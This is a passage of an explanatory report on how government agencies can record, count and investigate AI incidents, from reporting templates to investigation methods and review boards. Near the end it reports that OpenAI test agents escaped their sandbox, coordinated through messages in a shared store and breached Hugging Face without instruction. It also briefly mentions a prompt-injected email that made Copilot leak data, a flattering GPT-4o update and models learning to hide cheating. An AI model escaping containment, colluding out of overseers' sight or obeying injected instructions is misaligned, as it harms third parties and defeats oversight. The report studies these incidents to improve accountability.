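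The newest template, from July 2026, is by Sidhu and colleagues, who compared the other three approaches before writing their own.

| Field | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Incident or near-miss | Five levels, from hazard to disaster | Eight classes of serious incident | No separate field |
| Dates | Start and end | First known occurrence (optional) | Incident, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
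| AI system | Detailed technical documents | Name, version, task and autonomy (all optional) | EU registration number, serial number, software version | Name, version, intended use and actual use |
| Harm | Seven types and seven severity factors | Seven types; amounts are optional | Class of incident and number of users affected | Types, money lost, users and non-users affected |
| Cause | Technical factors and other factors | How the AI was involved | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Suspected factors |
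| Stage of report | None | None | Initial, follow-up or final | Initial, follow-up or final |
| Amount of use | None | Breadth of deployment, from pilot to widespread | None | None |

The OECD's compulsory fields are a title, a description, the AI's role, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A reporter could therefore leave out the date, the country, the name of the system and the agency that ran it. That makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a claimant may not know which software flagged her. An agency knows all four facts, so its own form should require them.

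The Commission's field for the number of "users affected" would work badly for benefits. The users of a fraud-flagging tool are caseworkers, and the people who lose money don't use it, so a literal answer after 60 payments were wrongly stopped would be zero. Sidhu and colleagues avoid this by counting users and non-users separately. The Commission's form also has fields for a serial number and a lot number, which suit a scanner or a pump better than software that runs on a vendor's servers.

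Dixon and Frase want compulsory reports to include a system card, a model card and a datasheet, which are documents that describe how a system works, what it is for and what data its developer trained it on. Investigators would find them valuable, but a caseworker can't supply them. An agency could ask the vendor for them once, store them in a register of its systems, and include only the system's register number and software version in each incident report.

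Menus of options can also be too coarse. The template by Sidhu and colleagues lists eight intended uses, such as medical diagnosis and content moderation, plus "other". Screening benefit claims and analysing intelligence would probably both fall under "other", so an agency would have to write its own menu. The OECD's list of ways an AI system can be involved in an incident has a single option for "overreliance and intentional misuse". That puts a caseworker who trusted a wrong score in the same category as an employee who used the tool to harass a neighbour.

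None of the four templates has a field for the number of decisions the system makes. The OECD's breadth of deployment comes closest, but "broad deployment" could mean a thousand decisions a year or ten million. Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size" as the number of people harmed, so it can't serve as a denominator. The templates also lack fields for what the reviewer could see on her screen and how long she had. An agency needs to add all three fields.

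### Facts first, causes later

When a claimant first reports that her payments have stopped, the agency can record the date, the software version and the score the tool gave her. It does not yet know why the tool flagged her or how many other people lost money. If the form requires a cause, the caseworker will have to guess, and a wrong guess can end the inquiry early. Waiting to file the report until the cause is known would prevent anyone from warning other offices sooner.

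Reporting in stages avoids both problems. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that a first report should contain only what a reporter can reasonably provide, and that every report about the same event should carry the same number. In their template, reporters describe what the system did, without explaining it, and enter suspected causes in a separate field. The European Commission asks for a likely cause in the first report and leaves the root cause until the final one.

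An agency could divide the fields like this:

| First report | Updates | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and when | More people found to be affected | Causes, with the evidence for them |
| System, version and output | Results of tests so far | Total number of people and total loss |
| Harm known so far | Changes to the suspected cause | Whether the harm can be undone |
| What the agency has done to stop it | Date of the next report | What the agency changed and whether it worked |

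The software version belongs in the first report because the vendor may install a new version the next day. Technical documents can be added later, since they will still exist in a month. Dixon and Frase also list the agency's response and an assessment of the ethical impact as information that becomes available only after the event.

An early report should be easy to correct. Marking a date as "estimated" helps an analyst judge how far to trust it, and "unknown" is better than a blank, which could also mean that the reporter forgot the question. The European Commission lets a company close a case as "non-reportable" if the company explains why, and its form states that a report is not an admission that the system failed. Both features give a company less reason to delay reporting until it is certain.

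Each stage of reporting needs a deadline, or the final report may never arrive. The European Commission published a separate form for the most capable general-purpose models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, gives the timetable for those models. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, updates follow every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. A company could delay the final report by never declaring an incident resolved, but it would then have to keep writing updates.

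### A record of one wrongful stop

Suppose the tool flags a woman who has recently moved house, a caseworker upholds the flag, and the agency stops her payments of £200 a week. The record might look like this:

| Field | First report, 25 March | Final report, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Payment stopped for a claimant who seems to be entitled to it | Payment wrongly stopped |
| Date payment stopped | 3 March (known) | No change |
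| Date detected | 24 March, when the claimant phoned | No change |
| Date payment resumed | Not yet | 14 April |
| Date fault corrected | Unknown | 11 May |
| System | Fraud-flagging tool, version 4.2 | No change |
| Output | Score of 87, with an image of the screen | No change |
| Loss | £600 so far | £1,200 over six weeks, since repaid, and £35 in bank charges |
| People affected | 1 known, others unknown | 60 |
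| Causes | Unknown; the claimant had recently moved | The tool treats a second address as a sign of fraud; the caseworker saw no reasons for the score and had four minutes |
| Action | Caseworker has reopened the file | Agency has repaid all 60 people and removed the address rule |
| Use | About 8,300 claims screened a month | No change |

The record has two end dates because the woman got her money back almost four weeks before the agency fixed the tool. Sidhu and colleagues define the end of an incident as the time when the system returned to normal, so their template would record only the date of the fix, 11 May. For another family, the tool might be fixed in May and the money repaid in July. An agency that recorded only the fix would consider that case resolved two months before the family was repaid.

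The agency should keep the first report when it adds the final one. An auditor can then see that on 25 March the agency knew of one person and suspected the address, and can ask why it took almost seven weeks to correct the fault.

Members of the public need a much shorter form. Dixon and Frase would ask them only to describe the incident, the AI system and the circumstances, though a claimant may not be able to describe the system.

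### How coders put reports into categories

An analyst can't add up 1,000 free-text descriptions, so someone has to code them, which means assigning each one to categories. There are several ready-made sets, and they answer different questions:

- For harm, CSET's AI Harm Framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm. A set from MIT's AI Risk Repository has seven domains with 24 subdomains.
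- For causes, another MIT set records whether a person or the AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.
- For the system, a set called Goals, Methods, and Failures records what the AI was for, what technique it used and what went wrong technically. Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential".

The AI Incident Database hosts all of these sets of categories. Sidhu and colleagues see this variety as useful, but say that the variety of legal definitions leaves companies unsure of their duties. They also say that nobody has applied any of the sets to the whole database, but Abraham and colleagues used a language model to label every incident in it by the MIT categories for their own study.

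Careful coders can still label the same record differently. In the wrongful stop, one might choose "data" because the tool relied on an address, another "model" because it gave the address too much weight, and a third "organisation" because the caseworker had four minutes. All three are right, so a form that allows only one cause makes the choice arbitrary. Dixon and Frase recommend recording technical and other factors separately, partly to learn more about how people and AI interact. One incident can also cause several kinds of harm. In their example, a face recognition system that wrongly marks Black shoppers as likely thieves may violate their rights, distress them and cost them money.

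To find out how consistent its coding is, an agency can give the same records to two people who work separately. Suppose they each read 100 reports and decide whether a caseworker relied too heavily on the tool:

| | Coder B: over-reliance | Coder B: something else |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: over-reliance | 10 | 10 |
| Coder A: something else | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 reports, which sounds good. But over-reliance is uncommon in these reports, so two people who assigned labels at random would also agree on most of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

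κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agree, 0.85, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Coder A chose over-reliance for 20% of reports and coder B for 15%. By chance, they would both choose it for 3% of reports (0.20 × 0.15) and both reject it for 68% (0.80 × 0.85), so *p*ₑ is 0.71. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often want at least 0.6, and preferably 0.8, before they rely on a category.

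Low agreement between coders can create false trends. If coder B handled last year's reports and coder A handles this year's, cases of over-reliance could appear to rise by a third, from 15 to 20 per 100, even if the caseworkers' behaviour had not changed. The agency could write a clearer rule, such as "choose over-reliance only if the reviewer had evidence against the output and time to read it", and test the coders again.

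High agreement between two coders doesn't prove that their labels are right, because both can follow the same bad rule. A language model may also label thousands of reports consistently and make the same mistake in all of them. An agency that uses one should compare a sample of its labels with labels assigned by trained people.

The agency should also keep the original descriptions, because categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of technical methods written before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Most incidents would now fall under "other". With the original descriptions, someone can reclassify the old reports.

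### Why a count is not a rate

Even perfectly coded records cannot show by themselves how dangerous a system is. The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

An increase in the total number of reported incidents could come from more use of AI, more frequent harm per use, or reporting of a larger share of harms. Abraham and colleagues make this argument about public AI databases, where the amount of use and the share of harms reported are usually unknown.

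Suppose a second, smaller benefits agency uses a different fraud-flagging tool:

| In one year | Larger agency | Smaller agency |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrongly lose payment | 100 | 30 |
| Claims screened | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 claims | 1 | 2 |
| Claims flagged | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 flags | 20 | 10 |

The larger agency has more than three times as many incidents, but its claimants are half as likely to lose money wrongly. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 1.3 to 3.0.

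The last row reverses the ranking because the smaller agency's tool flags one claim in five, compared with one in 20 at the larger agency. Each of its flags is less likely to end in a wrongful stop, but a claim is four times as likely to be flagged. Claims screened is the better denominator for comparing the risk to claimants, and flags for measuring how often a reviewed flag ends in harm. A vendor allowed to choose the denominator will probably pick the one that makes its tool look better, so the agency should specify it in advance.

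Both rates are also accurate only if the agencies notice every wrongful stop. If the larger agency recorded only half of them, its real total would be 200, and claimants would face the same risk at both agencies. The federal studies of hospitals' reporting systems showed that differences of that size are realistic.

### Medical device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run into these difficulties on a large scale. Its medical device database, MAUDE, collects mandatory reports from manufacturers and hospitals and voluntary reports from patients and clinicians. Manufacturers must report, usually within 30 days, deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

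The FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 170 people working full time. An agency that requires reports also has to budget for people to read them, or for software to pick out the ones that matter.

Some of the reports are duplicates. A hospital, a manufacturer and a patient may all describe the same injury, and an analyst who can't match their reports will count three injuries. An agency should link such reports under one incident number and keep them all, because they can contain different information. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the FAA's reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

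MAUDE reports also often lack the information needed to identify a cause. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that contain AI and judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of the events, about a quarter. Another 148 reports, about a third, contained too little information to tell. The true number of AI-related events in that sample could therefore be anywhere from somewhat under 108 to 256.

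Free-text reports can still show how devices fail. In *More than Algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Problems with how people used the device made up only 7%, but they were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm.

Harmless user errors rarely reach the database, so that last figure does not show that user errors are four times as dangerous. A manufacturer can detect a bad image from the device's own logs even if nobody was hurt, but it may not learn that a doctor misread a result until a patient is harmed. The finding is still a good reason to look harder for failures in how people and devices interact.

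The FDA warns against using MAUDE alone to calculate how often events happen or to compare devices. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 devices that contain AI and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety.

MAUDE probably would not have filled the gap at the Department of Veterans Affairs either, because general-purpose chatbots that draft clinical notes are not usually regulated as medical devices.

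### Crash reports for automated driving

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its Standing General Order applies to named carmakers, software developers and operators. The order covers self-driving vehicles and cars with driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a person remains responsible. A crash counts under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

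Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those in which someone is killed or sent to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off. Companies must include less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They do not have to report less serious crashes involving driver assistance.

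NHTSA publishes the reports, and it is tempting to rank companies by the totals. There are several reasons not to:

- The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so a company may have more crashes only because it has more cars on the road.
- Some cars send crash data to their maker automatically. A carmaker that relies on drivers to complain will learn of fewer crashes and report fewer.
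- The vehicle's maker and its operator may both report the same crash.
- A report does not assign blame. A self-driving car that another driver hits from behind at a red light is in the data too.

Differences in monitoring can greatly distort comparisons between companies. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other of 10, the company with better monitoring will look nine times as dangerous.

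Trends are also hard to read when reporting rules change. Before June 2025, a driver-assistance crash was reportable if a vehicle had to be towed away. Towing alone is no longer enough, so the number of reports could fall even if driving is no safer. An agency that changes its reporting threshold should count incidents under both the old and new rules for a few months.

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report how far they drive as well as their collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate collisions per mile there. A benefits agency is in an even better position to calculate an incident rate, because its own software already counts every claim.

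### Public databases of AI incidents

For most kinds of AI, no government collects compulsory reports, so researchers use public databases. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them on 13 October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues. The reports are mostly press articles that members of the public submit and editors review. The database's incident numbers have since reached at least 1400, the number for the West Midlands police error.

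The database depends on a small group of people. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* described such databases as relying on volunteer data entry and irregular donations. Wei and Heim add that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. They also say that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. A journalist can report that a tool wrongly accused someone of fraud, but rarely knows the software version or what the caseworker saw.

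The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to scan news articles from around the world, group those about the same event and assign labels such as the type of harm, industry and country. This automation makes the monitor much larger, with many thousands of entries. According to Perset and colleagues, in early 2025 it drew only on reputable news outlets, selected by web traffic ranking. It could easily miss a local newspaper's story about errors at a county benefits office. The OECD also planned to accept reports from the public, partly to make the data more representative.

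Journalists also decide which events become news, so a rise in the number of incidents in either database may reflect a change in what they choose to cover. After a fatal crash, for example, reporters may cover minor crashes they would have ignored a month earlier.

People who want a simple answer can easily read too much into incident data. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that fraud using deepfakes was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later the Guardian ran a story whose headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The claim may well be true, but an informal blog post based on press reports could not establish how common the fraud is.

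The same researchers tried to correct the counts statistically for reporting delays, public attention as measured by Google searches, and the amount of use. They had no direct measure of deepfake use, so they counted how many people had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. This is a weak substitute because one person can make many deepfakes without bookmarking any program.

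They concluded that no such model could measure the risk on its own. They proposed that expert panels use the data to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Health officials did this when case counts were unreliable during the COVID-19 pandemic. A phase is vaguer than a rate, but it can be enough to decide whether a problem needs closer monitoring or new rules. It would be a poor substitute for counting decisions when an agency is assessing its own tools.

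### How far the databases cover government

Public databases can help an agency plan a new system. A department that wants to screen benefit claims can look up earlier failures in other countries and test for the same faults. It needs only a few well-documented cases and doesn't have to know how common the failures are. A single report that a tool treated moving house as suspicious is enough to justify checking whether the new tool does the same.

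The databases are much less useful for measuring how often government AI fails. Press coverage depends on leaks, court cases and requests for records, and few of those concern small losses spread across many families. Military and intelligence systems are secret, so the public learns mainly of failures that are too large to hide. An agency with no entries may have avoided failures through care or luck, or it may have kept them private. Even a large official reporting system can lack any mention of AI, as the Department of Veterans Affairs' patient safety reports did.

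Researchers would also have trouble finding all the government cases that the databases do contain. The OECD's list has an industry field that uses a standard international classification, which includes public administration and defence. A coder might reasonably put a public hospital under health and a state school under education, so a search for public administration would miss both. The field for the deploying organisation is optional free text. A yes-or-no field for whether a public body used the system would solve most of this.

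The definition of AI can also lead to overcounting. The AI Incident Database includes Australia's Robodebt scheme, although the scheme relied on simple averaging. Robodebt belongs in any study of automated government, but a researcher who counts it as an AI failure will overstate what AI has done.

Agencies could make their failures much easier to study. US federal agencies already list their AI uses in OMB's yearly inventory. If each entry had a permanent number, and each incident record included it, an analyst could match failures to systems. If agencies also published how many decisions each system made, outsiders could calculate incident rates and notice when two agencies using the same tool had very different results. Classified programmes could give these figures to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

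## How incidents are investigated

An investigation tries to explain the events that an incident record describes. When the woman who had moved house phoned the benefits agency on 24 March, staff could see within a day that her payments had stopped and that the fraud tool had given her a score of 87. They needed another eight weeks to find out why the tool scored her so high and why the caseworker didn't catch the mistake.

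### The steps of an investigation

Most investigations follow roughly this order, though new evidence often sends investigators back a step:

1. Make the situation safe by restoring the woman's payments and pausing other stops that may share the fault.
2. Sort the incident by severity. One wrongful stop might get an afternoon of a supervisor's time, while 60 that look alike deserve a team.
3. Preserve the evidence, including a copy of the software as it was that day.
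4. Reconstruct the timeline from logs, messages and interviews, and mark the gaps.
5. List the possible causes.
6. Test each one, if possible by repeating the event with a single thing changed.
7. Write the findings, keeping what the evidence establishes apart from what is only likely and what nobody knows.

Making a system safe can destroy evidence. If the vendor replaces a tool on the day of a complaint, nobody can later check what the old version would have done with a different address. The agency should copy the old version first, unless the delay would put someone in danger.

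With that copy, investigators can rerun the woman's file without her second address. If the score drops from 87 to 20 and nothing else has changed, the address caused the high score in her case. They should repeat the test on the other 59 files, and on the files of some people who moved but were not flagged, to see whether the address matters only in combination with something else.

To test the four-minute limit, investigators could mix the 60 files with ordinary ones and give them to caseworkers, allowing half the caseworkers four minutes per file and the other half twelve. Investigators must withhold the outcomes from the caseworkers, because a tenancy letter looks like obvious evidence to anyone who already knows that the claimant was innocent. If both groups miss the same number of errors, the time limit was probably not the main problem.

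### Evidence and how long it lasts

AI cases need some evidence that older kinds of investigation did not. The most demanding cases involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as a browser or a database. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators of these systems need. With staff actions and management rules added, the list suits most agency systems:

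| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and change log | Did an update cause the failure? | Vendor |
| Prompts and input data | What information did the system have? | Agency, vendor or both |
| Outputs, including any written reasoning | What did the system produce, and by what apparent steps? | Agency, vendor or both |
| Tool actions and errors | What did an agent look up, change or send? | Vendor, and the owner of each tool |
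| Staff actions | What did people see, decide and have time to do? | Agency |
| Targets, permissions and approvals | What had managers asked for and allowed? | Agency |

Prompts and logs can contain medical or financial details, so Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted version in the incident report and keep the full one for investigators who ask. Because keeping everything forever would be expensive and create a privacy risk, they suggest a standard retention period, with a longer one for systems that handle money or other sensitive tasks.

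The standard retention period can be short. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the company normally stored nothing. If the benefits tool's vendor deleted its logs after 30 days, the log for a payment stopped on 3 March would be gone on 2 April, nine days after the woman phoned. It would also be gone by the time a claimant won an appeal that took four months. An agency's contract should therefore set a retention period longer than the time people have to appeal plus the time appeals take.

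A "kill switch" bill introduced in the House would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

AI agents create gaps in the record that keeping logs for longer can't fill. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not record enough to trace what led to an action. An agent's log may also omit what happened in an earlier session, such as whether the agent or its user accepted a website's data policy.

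### Outputs that vary

Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. A fraud score is usually repeatable, but a chatbot that summarises medical notes may leave out an allergy in one run and include it in the next. A single correct rerun is therefore weak evidence that the reported failure did not happen.

If the chatbot omits the allergy with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one omission in *n* runs is:

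1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the failure has a 3% chance of occurring on each run, 20 reruns have only a 46% chance of reproducing it. Investigators would need 99 reruns to have a 95% chance. They would also need the same model version and settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how much the outputs vary. If the vendor has retired that version, they can test only its successor, and a successor that never omits the allergy doesn't show what the old version did.

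Even the developer may be unable to identify a single cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to its GPT-4o model had made it excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

### Three methods applied to one wrongful stop

A root cause analysis works backwards from the harm by repeatedly asking why:

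- Why did the payment stop? The caseworker upheld the flag.
- Why? She didn't see the letter that explained the new address.
- Why? It was in another program that took three minutes to open, and she had four minutes for the whole file.
- Why? Managers set the target on the assumption that the tool was usually right.
- Why did nobody correct that? The agency never measured how long a proper review took.

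This is quick and needs no special training. But a team that began by asking why the tool flagged the claimant would have found the address rule instead, and might have left the time limit unchanged. A careful team follows several branches but must still decide where to stop, and it may be tempted to stop at a cause that is easy to fix or that belongs to another department.

Fault tree analysis, which engineers developed in the 1960s for missile systems, is more exact. The analyst puts the harm at the top and breaks it down into combinations of events joined by AND and OR. For an entitled person to lose payment, the tool must wrongly flag her AND the caseworker must uphold the flag. The wrong flag may come from the address rule OR from some other error. With *A* for an address error, *O* for another error and *U* for an upheld flag, the probability of a wrongful stop is:

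P(stop) = P(*A*) × P(*U* given *A*) + P(*O*) × P(*U* given *O*)

(This assumes that each wrong flag has only one of the two sources.)

Suppose the address rule produces 300 of the 1,000 wrong flags and caseworkers miss 60 of these, or 20%. They miss 40 of the other 700, or about 6%. The agency can then compare repairs:

| Repair | Wrongful stops a year |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Halve the share of wrong flags that caseworkers miss | 50 |
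| Remove the address rule | 40 |
| Do both | 20 |

The arithmetic depends on keeping the two miss rates separate. An analyst who applied the overall rate of 10% to every wrong flag would expect the address rule to cause 30 wrongful stops instead of 60, and would rank the repairs in the wrong order. The tree also includes only the events the analyst thought of. It has no branch for frauds that the agency would miss without the address rule, which would need a separate tree. It also does not show why nobody questioned the four-minute target for so long, because that was a lasting condition, not an event with a probability.

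Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a system-theoretic model of accidents called STAMP and a procedure for investigating them called CAST. In STAMP, people and organisations maintain safety by giving instructions and receiving feedback, and harm occurs when their control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. A CAST investigator states the harm and the rule that should have prevented it, maps who controls whom, asks why each person's or organisation's decisions seemed reasonable at the time, and then looks for weaknesses in the system as a whole.

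For the wrongful stop, the rule might be that nobody loses payment until a person has examined the evidence. The map would include these controllers:

| Controller | Decision | Feedback that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Upheld the flag | Whether the flags she had upheld earlier were right |
| Manager | Set a target of four minutes per file | How many upheld flags were wrong |
| Vendor | Made the tool sensitive to second addresses | Results of the agency's appeals |

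All three made reasonable decisions with the information they had, and none of them learned about the errors. An investigator using CAST would therefore recommend sending appeal results to all three, which neither of the other methods led to here. CAST's weakness is the effort it takes, since investigators have to interview people at every level, including the vendor's staff. The result can also be a long list of shortcomings that doesn't show which matters most. A fault tree can help to rank them.

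There is little evidence on which method works best. Researchers usually compare methods by applying several to the same accident. In 2014, Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson applied three to a train derailment at Grayrigg in England. STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly, while the other two methods gave more concise findings, and the researchers considered the older approach still viable. Such comparisons show what a method reveals, but researchers would have to follow organisations for years after they adopted it to show that it prevents more harm. Until someone does, an agency can reasonably use root cause analysis for single cases, and a fault tree and CAST together for the serious ones.

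### A framework for AI agents

None of these methods was designed for a system that plans its own steps, so Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions called the system prompt, and the surrounding code that connects the model to its tools.
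- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails, or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent does. It may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its scoring tool with an agent that opens each file, searches for documents and recommends a decision. The document store times out during a search (a contextual factor). The agent treats the lack of a result as proof that no tenancy letter exists (an error of understanding). Its system prompt required it to finish every file and gave it no way to report missing evidence (a system factor). Each finding requires a different repair. The agency fixes the document store, while the vendor changes the prompt and tests how the agent handles failed searches.

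Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" only to sort observable errors, not to imply that the agent thinks as people do. An agent's written reasoning can help identify an error, but it does not always match the process that produced the action. Developers can make this mismatch worse if they penalise a model for writing about cheating, because it may learn to cheat without writing about it.

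The case study in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* shows how little outsiders can learn about an incident without logs. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information suggests possible causes, such as filters that failed to detect the hidden instructions. It doesn't show whether Copilot mistook those instructions for the user's or followed them for some other reason, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the fix addressed the cause.

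The framework also concentrates on the agent and has no category for a rushed reviewer or a target set by a manager, so an agency would need to combine it with a method such as CAST. It is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that investigators who use it reach better conclusions.

### Who should investigate

Who investigates an incident affects the findings as much as the method does, because investigating bodies differ in the questions they ask and the records they can obtain.

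| | The agency itself | An inspector general | An independent board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | Days or weeks | Months | A year or more |
| Access | Its own staff and systems, and vendors' records if the contract allows | All the agency's records, and subpoenas for documents held by others | Whatever its founding law provides |
| Independence | Low, especially if senior managers made the key decisions | Reports to Congress as well as the agency | Outside the bodies it investigates |
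| Best use | Single cases and most near-misses | Repeated failures in one agency, or a suspected cover-up | Deaths, and failures that involve several agencies or companies |

An agency has to investigate most incidents itself because nobody else could investigate 100 wrongful stops a year. But Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that an agency shouldn't be the only judge of a failure its own leaders may have caused.

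Inspectors general have better access and can publish warnings before they finish, as the one at Veterans Affairs did after three months. But they usually look at one agency at a time, and their independence has limits. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one at Veterans Affairs.

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, is the usual model for an independent board. It regulates nobody and cannot order changes, so it has no rules or licensing decisions of its own to defend. It can subpoena evidence, and it invites manufacturers, operators and unions to contribute specialists, but it keeps the analysis and the finding of probable cause for itself. An AI board would need a similar arrangement, because only a vendor's engineers fully understand its model.

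The NTSB's inquiry into the 2025 collision over Washington shows what an investigator can find when it can examine more than one organisation. Besides the badly placed helicopter route, the probable cause included an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to tell pilots about instrument errors, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. An Army inquiry and an aviation inquiry would each have had little authority to examine the other side's failures. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

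A board needs the power to demand information because it can't know in advance what it will need. Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue that reporting rules fix a list of facts beforehand, while the important questions often emerge only after a serious event.

### Safety and discipline

Annex 13, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation. It keeps the investigation separate from any inquiry into blame or liability and requires the investigating authority to be independent. It also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation. US law goes further by barring NTSB reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

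The US Air Force runs two separate inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them, and it keeps those statements confidential. A second board collects its own evidence and writes a public report that commanders and courts can use.

An agency could divide its work in the same way. Both inquiries would get the logs, the screen image and the management targets, because these exist regardless of what anyone later says. Only the safety investigators would hear the caseworker explain in confidence that she had stopped reading the files. If they found that someone had deliberately harmed claimants, they would refer the matter to the disciplinary investigators without sharing the confidential interviews.

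The separation may require witnesses to give two interviews, and it may leave a family feeling that the agency is hiding the most honest account. The agency can address much of that concern by publishing the safety findings and the facts behind them, but not the witness statements.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to apply the aviation model to computers. After a 2021 executive order, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. It published three reviews, on the Log4j software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service that exposed the accounts of senior US officials.

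The Microsoft review was a good argument for outside investigation. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a corporate culture that gave security too little priority. Microsoft had also publicly explained how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial key, but it had found no evidence for that explanation. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

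The board was much weaker than the NTSB. It could not issue subpoenas, its members had other jobs, and some worked for companies that competed with those under review. The executive order had directed it to begin with the SolarWinds breach, which had compromised several federal agencies, but it reviewed Log4j instead. The department had created the board without a law of its own, so it could end the board at any time. In January 2025 it dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

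Members of Congress have since proposed replacements. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill would establish a joint review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board that handled only cyberattacks would have no reason to examine wrongly stopped benefits, so Congress would need to include harm from agencies' ordinary use of AI in the board's mandate.

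### The Hugging Face breach

The strongest recent test of voluntary investigation began in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told them to. The timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's own technical report:

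| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages in a shared software store; an internal team notices some of this, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are misusing the store; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the store; they take it offline and preserve its contents |
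| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

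On 5 July the staff made the system safe and preserved the evidence. But they treated the episode mainly as a security fault, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. Tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

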